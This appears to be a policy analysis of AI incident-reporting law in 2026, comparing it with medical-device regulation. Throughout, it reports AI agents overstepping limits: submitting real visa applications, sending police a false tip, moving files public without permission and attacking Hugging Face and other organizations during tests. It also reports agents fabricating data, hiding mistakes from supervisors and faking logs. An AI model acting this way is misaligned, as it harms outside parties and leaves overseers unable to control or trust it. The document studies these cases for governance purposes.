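Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, about five months after the first applications.

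These delays can't be ranked because they cover different intervals. The Medicare delay runs from when OpenAI discovered the breach to when it told the victim. The visa delay runs from the first event to public disclosure, so it includes any time before Anthropic noticed.

In another incident, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Had SB 53 applied, Anthropic would probably still have met the law's 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI would have missed that deadline in the Medicare case, where it stayed silent for a month.

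A short deadline therefore helps only if the company monitors its models closely. Like AI companies, device makers can delay a report by continuing to investigate.

SB 53 didn't clearly require a report to California in any of these cases. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such incident so far has clearly met the law's definition of a reportable incident. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have made a difference.

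Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Federal law requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, but most of the reported AI attacks didn't expose any.

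### OpenAI's voluntary disclosures

On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that the company's agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. All six incidents involved systems still in development.

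These incidents are the kind of early warning that the device rule on malfunctions is meant to catch, and SB 53 would probably have missed most of them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them. But it chose which ones to publish, so, as with MAUDE, the number is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen, and a developer that publishes nothing may look safer.

Voluntary disclosure has also been uneven. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a formal report in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

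### The European Union's response

In October the Commission formally requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, including Claude's attacks on three organizations during tests, and about whether any victims were in the EU. Euronews called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

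As of early December, the AI Office had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, although Fischer and Presta wrote in November that it had judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A spokesperson said then that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could start in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

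The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but the case may not be simple. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, and the companies could rely on the exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then be enforcing a different duty, so it would not have to argue over what a serious incident is.

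### The White House task force

President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, in late September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The visa applications prompted the group's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In October it told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

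This sounded like an order, but no new rule supported it. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

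The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition excludes attacks directed by outsiders. The agencies recommend that companies notify the government, the affected parties and the public.

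The Hugging Face attack clearly fits this definition, and the visa applications probably do too. According to Hoefer, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define near misses and set up channels for companies to share them. This is closer in scope to the device rule than SB 53 is, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

About a month later, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. An unnamed official said that the old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software company with a news page, so its account needs more caution than an official text would. As described, the advice leaves each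 agency to decide how to apply it, and it would not stop a state attorney general or an injured company from suing.

Emergent doesn't mention a request from developers for this protection, so it doesn't count as traced influence.

### The case for protecting companies that report

A useful incident report covers what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards didn't work. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible, or to decide that the event wasn't reportable. Arnold and Llerena note that volunteering information can also bring a company more scrutiny than staying quiet.

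One remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from some legal consequences if it reports an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. Under a narrow version, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over a break-in but could not use OpenAI's report as evidence. Under a broad version, OpenAI might escape a penalty for the break-in itself by reporting it.

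The narrow version is easier to defend because it removes a reason not to report incidents without weakening the deterrent to careless testing. The EU has taken a smaller step in this direction. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

However, safe harbors can only encourage a company to report what it already knows, and in the Philadelphia case Anthropic took about two months to notice the problem. A company that expects nobody to find out also has little need for protection. Safe harbors probably work best alongside a legal duty to report and some chance that an outsider will discover the incident.

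### GovAI's recommendations and California's reply

In September 2026 the research organization GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to close these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, and the events of 2026 supply an example for each:

| Recommendation | A problem from 2026 that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents that hid mistakes or moved files without permission came to light only because OpenAI chose to say so |
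| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own test |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents faked parts of their activity logs |
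| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | Candid reports can help plaintiffs and prosecutors |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The outside inquiry didn't examine OpenAI's fixes |

The first two recommendations would make the most difference to SB 53, because they would extend it to events like the Hugging Face attack. The recommendation on investigations would probably cost the most, and it would need more qualified investigators than METR and Redwood can supply.

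California's Office of Emergency Services has defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company." This is fair, since state emergency officials don't necessarily need to know when a criminal steals an AI company employee's password.

But the Hugging Face attack was not that kind of incident. The federal guidance separates attacks on computer systems from cases in which the AI itself oversteps its limits. A state law could make the same distinction and require reports only when the AI oversteps. It could also keep those reports short, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and let officials ask for more when an event looks serious.

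Governor Newsom's office said SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs," and OpenAI has since called for a stronger version. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Calvin thinks the earlier bill's mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. Nobody can test either claim because SB 1047 never became law.

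A broader law would also give the state more work. METR's 44 cases include only what outsiders could find, and a duty to report near misses would probably bring in many more. California could end up with more reports than it can handle, as the FDA did in the 1990s, unless it also hires people who can read them and question the companies.

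## 2026: What AI companies ask of lawmakers, and how they differ from device makers

In most of its 2025 letters to California, the AI industry asked for a lighter law. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly asking for binding rules, although the details changed from month to month.

### OpenAI's new position on SB 53

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements. It said it planned to sign the EU code of practice and had agreed to work with a federal center on testing its models.

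A month after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted to add monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). OpenAI had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

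Monitoring would help a developer notice an incident sooner, but it would not change the law's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition is why state officials said the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's policy chief went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposes that a developer promptly notify any organization whose security its models get around during development or evaluation, if the models then access, change or destroy protected systems or confidential information. This would have covered the attack, but the notice would have gone to Hugging Face, which already knew about the break-in, and not to California's officials. Lehane also supports federal incident reporting, but OpenAI was still working out which incidents it should cover.

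OpenAI endorsed four more California bills at the same time. Two of them would create a system for choosing qualified AI evaluators and set rules for AI auditors, which would weaken the 2025 objection from BSA, a software association, that audits were premature. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI's endorsement could affect the governor's decision but not the text.

OpenAI wants mandatory national rules that apply only to the few companies at the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the company's blueprint for such rules because it omits prerequisites for its main obligations. For instance, a duty to publish comparable test results means little until there is agreement on the tests.

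### Three versions of Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published a new plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It lists five elements of a good law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry.

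| | June framework | October draft bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, perhaps with licenses | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | Several options, including an agency or a court | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
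| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal rules are mainly a minimum, as Amodei explained in December |

An Anthropic spokesperson said the October bill represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is accurate on court enforcement, which the framework had offered as one option, but much less accurate on evaluators. In June Anthropic had warned that developers might seek out whichever evaluator asked the least of them, and had suggested government ratings and random assignment as remedies.

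Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the October draft had no standards or licenses for evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The private reviewers that device makers have paid since 1997 work under tighter rules, because the FDA accredits them and makes the final decision itself.

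The draft also made it hard to stop a model. If an evaluator found that a model was about to help someone release a biological weapon, the evaluator would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

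Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim reads the draft as self-protection by a company the executive branch had targeted, and a judge can stop officials from using a safety law to punish a company they dislike. That reason supports court review, but it doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves or explain why Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

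Anthropic soon promised to rewrite the preemption clause. On December 7 Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) that he also conceded the clause was too broad.

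Device makers' associations sent Congress a draft bill in 1995. Comparing it with the 1997 Act shows which of their proposals became law. If Congress adopts any of Anthropic's wording, the leaked bill will allow the same comparison.

Anthropic's June definition of a critical safety incident is broader than SB 53's in one way, because it includes the theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt. The 15-day reporting deadline starts once the developer has facts that would lead it to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't delay a report just by continuing to investigate. But the rule on deception is the same as California's. If state officials read SB 53 correctly, Anthropic's definition would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

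The November plan is far stricter than the October bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both commercial releases and internal training or use. The plan is closer to FDA approval than anything California has enacted. The AI Now Institute had doubted that approval could work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses. Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem by testing for a few dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

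The plan would also require more than Anthropic does itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company now waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve later ones, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. A company that fears losing ground to competitors might reasonably accept a long wait only if they must wait too, though recommending a long wait is also easier than adopting one.

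### Preemption and liability

The main federal bill would also override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The largest developers would have been audited twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July, would displace SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Unlike Anthropic's October draft, it doesn't let evaluators certify themselves.

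The Supreme Court let federal law block most design lawsuits over medical devices only when the FDA had reviewed the device's safety. The AI bills would displace state safety laws even though no federal agency approves models before release. They would use outside evaluators instead of agency approval, so the evaluators' quality matters a great deal.

OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite positions on liability. OpenAI backed a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Anthropic says in its June framework that following federal rules should not give a company immunity or a safe harbor under state law.

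In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the AI labs of predicting a possible catastrophe while asking the government for a "liability shield," which he refused to provide. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack and said the labs could slow down at any time. The accusation about a liability shield fits OpenAI's support for the state bill better than it fits Anthropic's framework. The White House has since become a little more accommodating, reportedly advising agencies to be lenient with companies that report incidents.

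### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost double its earlier spending. Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple its earlier spending, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic spent about as much in six months as AdvaMed spends in a year at its 2025 rate. Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same half-year, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

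AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than twice what AdvaMed has reported spending on lobbying since 2003 and over a thousand times what its political action committee spent in the 2024 election cycle. The committee's figure excludes donations by member companies and their executives.

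These totals don't show what the money bought. The companies also lobby about data centers, and the campaign donors don't all want the same rules. But the AI industry has more to spend on elections than device makers' associations ever had, and it is spending before Congress has settled the basic rules.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On this view, a rich company asks for rules that it can afford and smaller competitors can't. Exempting small developers, as both OpenAI and Anthropic propose, answers part of the objection. The exemption doesn't help a competitor that is behind the leading companies but large enough for the rules to apply.

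Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, has a similar suspicion, but while Sacks objects to new regulation, she thinks AI companies want to escape existing laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that they are asking for a special regulator, preemption of state law and exemptions from antitrust law because "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones." She wants state attorneys general and injured people to be able to sue, so that the law can still be enforced against an industry that has captured a federal agency.

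Lawsuits did make cars and drugs safer, as Teachout says, but they work less well for near misses because a plaintiff normally has to show harm. She also treats the companies as more united than they are. Anthropic's June framework would have kept state injury claims and left states free to legislate until Congress passed a strong law. Anthropic's October draft fits her description much better.

The companies say voluntary promises aren't enough. Amodei argues that one careless developer could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well. Lehane says frontier labs now largely set their own rules and that democratic standards should replace those rules.

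Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Anthropic has given something up by delaying the training of its next model from November to January. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company.

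A company's motives are hard to establish, and they matter less than the text when judging a law. A law that requires licensed evaluators and lets the government block a release would constrain Anthropic much more than one that lets evaluators certify themselves, whatever the company's motives.

"Capture" is also an awkward word for the present situation. It usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates, and the United States has no frontier AI agency. Even for medical devices, capture explains less than critics often assume, since Shapiro and Foote both trace much of the system to the 1976 law. If that law did so much to shape device regulation, the drafts now circulating in Congress deserve at least as much attention as any later lobbying of a regulator.

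### How the two industries differ

AdvaMed has hundreds of members and deals mainly with one agency and Congress. In AI, a handful of developers deal with Congress, several states and the European Union. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* shows that these governments' rules differ in coverage and deadlines. A small group of rich companies can coordinate easily, but it has to win in many places, and the strictest deadline tends to become the practical one. Companies also sometimes depart from the industry's position, as Anthropic did when it supported SB 53. For now, this makes industry influence less likely to weaken oversight. Broad federal preemption would remove most of that protection, because companies would then need to win only once.

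AI models can also do harm before release, unlike a pacemaker, which can't hurt a patient while it is still in the factory. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. At that stage there are no hospitals or customers to complain, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A company that wants to limit oversight only has to keep a law focused on released products. This makes industry influence more likely to weaken oversight, although both OpenAI and Amodei now want rules that cover the period before release.

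There is also no agreed way to count AI incidents, whereas a registry can give a failure rate for a hip implant. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that found the message board joined the attack. That could be counted as one incident, 700 incidents or a failure rate of 58 percent. It could also be counted as one bad test among all those OpenAI ran that month, which would make such failures look very rare.

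AI developers hold the usage data, and they will probably help define what must be reported. A House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would require them to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days, and the Commerce Department would set the thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Officials need technical advice, but the consultation also gives companies a chance to narrow the law after it passes, with little public attention. Without an agreed count of incidents, their influence is more likely to weaken oversight.

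Delaying a rule helps AI companies more than device makers because AI products change faster. Device makers gained about five years when the FDA withdrew its 2011 draft on modified devices, and many of the products involved were still similar at the end. Anthropic released three models in ten weeks in the fall of 2026. A rule that arrives even one year late may describe tests for models that hardly anyone still uses, and a law that no agency can update will weaken without any further lobbying. This fast pace also makes industry influence **more likely** to weaken oversight. But embarrassing incidents also happen quickly, and OpenAI went from resisting SB 53 to asking for more of it within about a year.

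The last major difference is that AI has no agency like the FDA, which has mixed effects. No AI regulator depends on developers' fees, so the industry has no regular negotiation where it can trade money for faster reviews. But no US regulator can keep a frontier model off the market for lack of evidence, and AI Now considered that power the FDA's main source of leverage. Because AI developers don't need permission to release a model, they also lack the reason device makers have to want a well-staffed regulator.

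Outside evaluators already rely on developers for access, and under Anthropic's October draft they could also rely on them for income, much as the FDA relies on industry fees. The June framework suggested a common industry fund instead, which would keep a developer from directly rewarding a lenient evaluator. The lack of an agency makes industry influence more likely to weaken oversight today, but lawmakers could still design a regulator that avoids that kind of dependence.

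Public attention may offset some of this, because it is harder for an industry to quietly weaken a rule that voters care about. Most voters have never heard of substantial equivalence, but Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, told Stanton that voters in the 2026 midterms sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI." Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, though Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.
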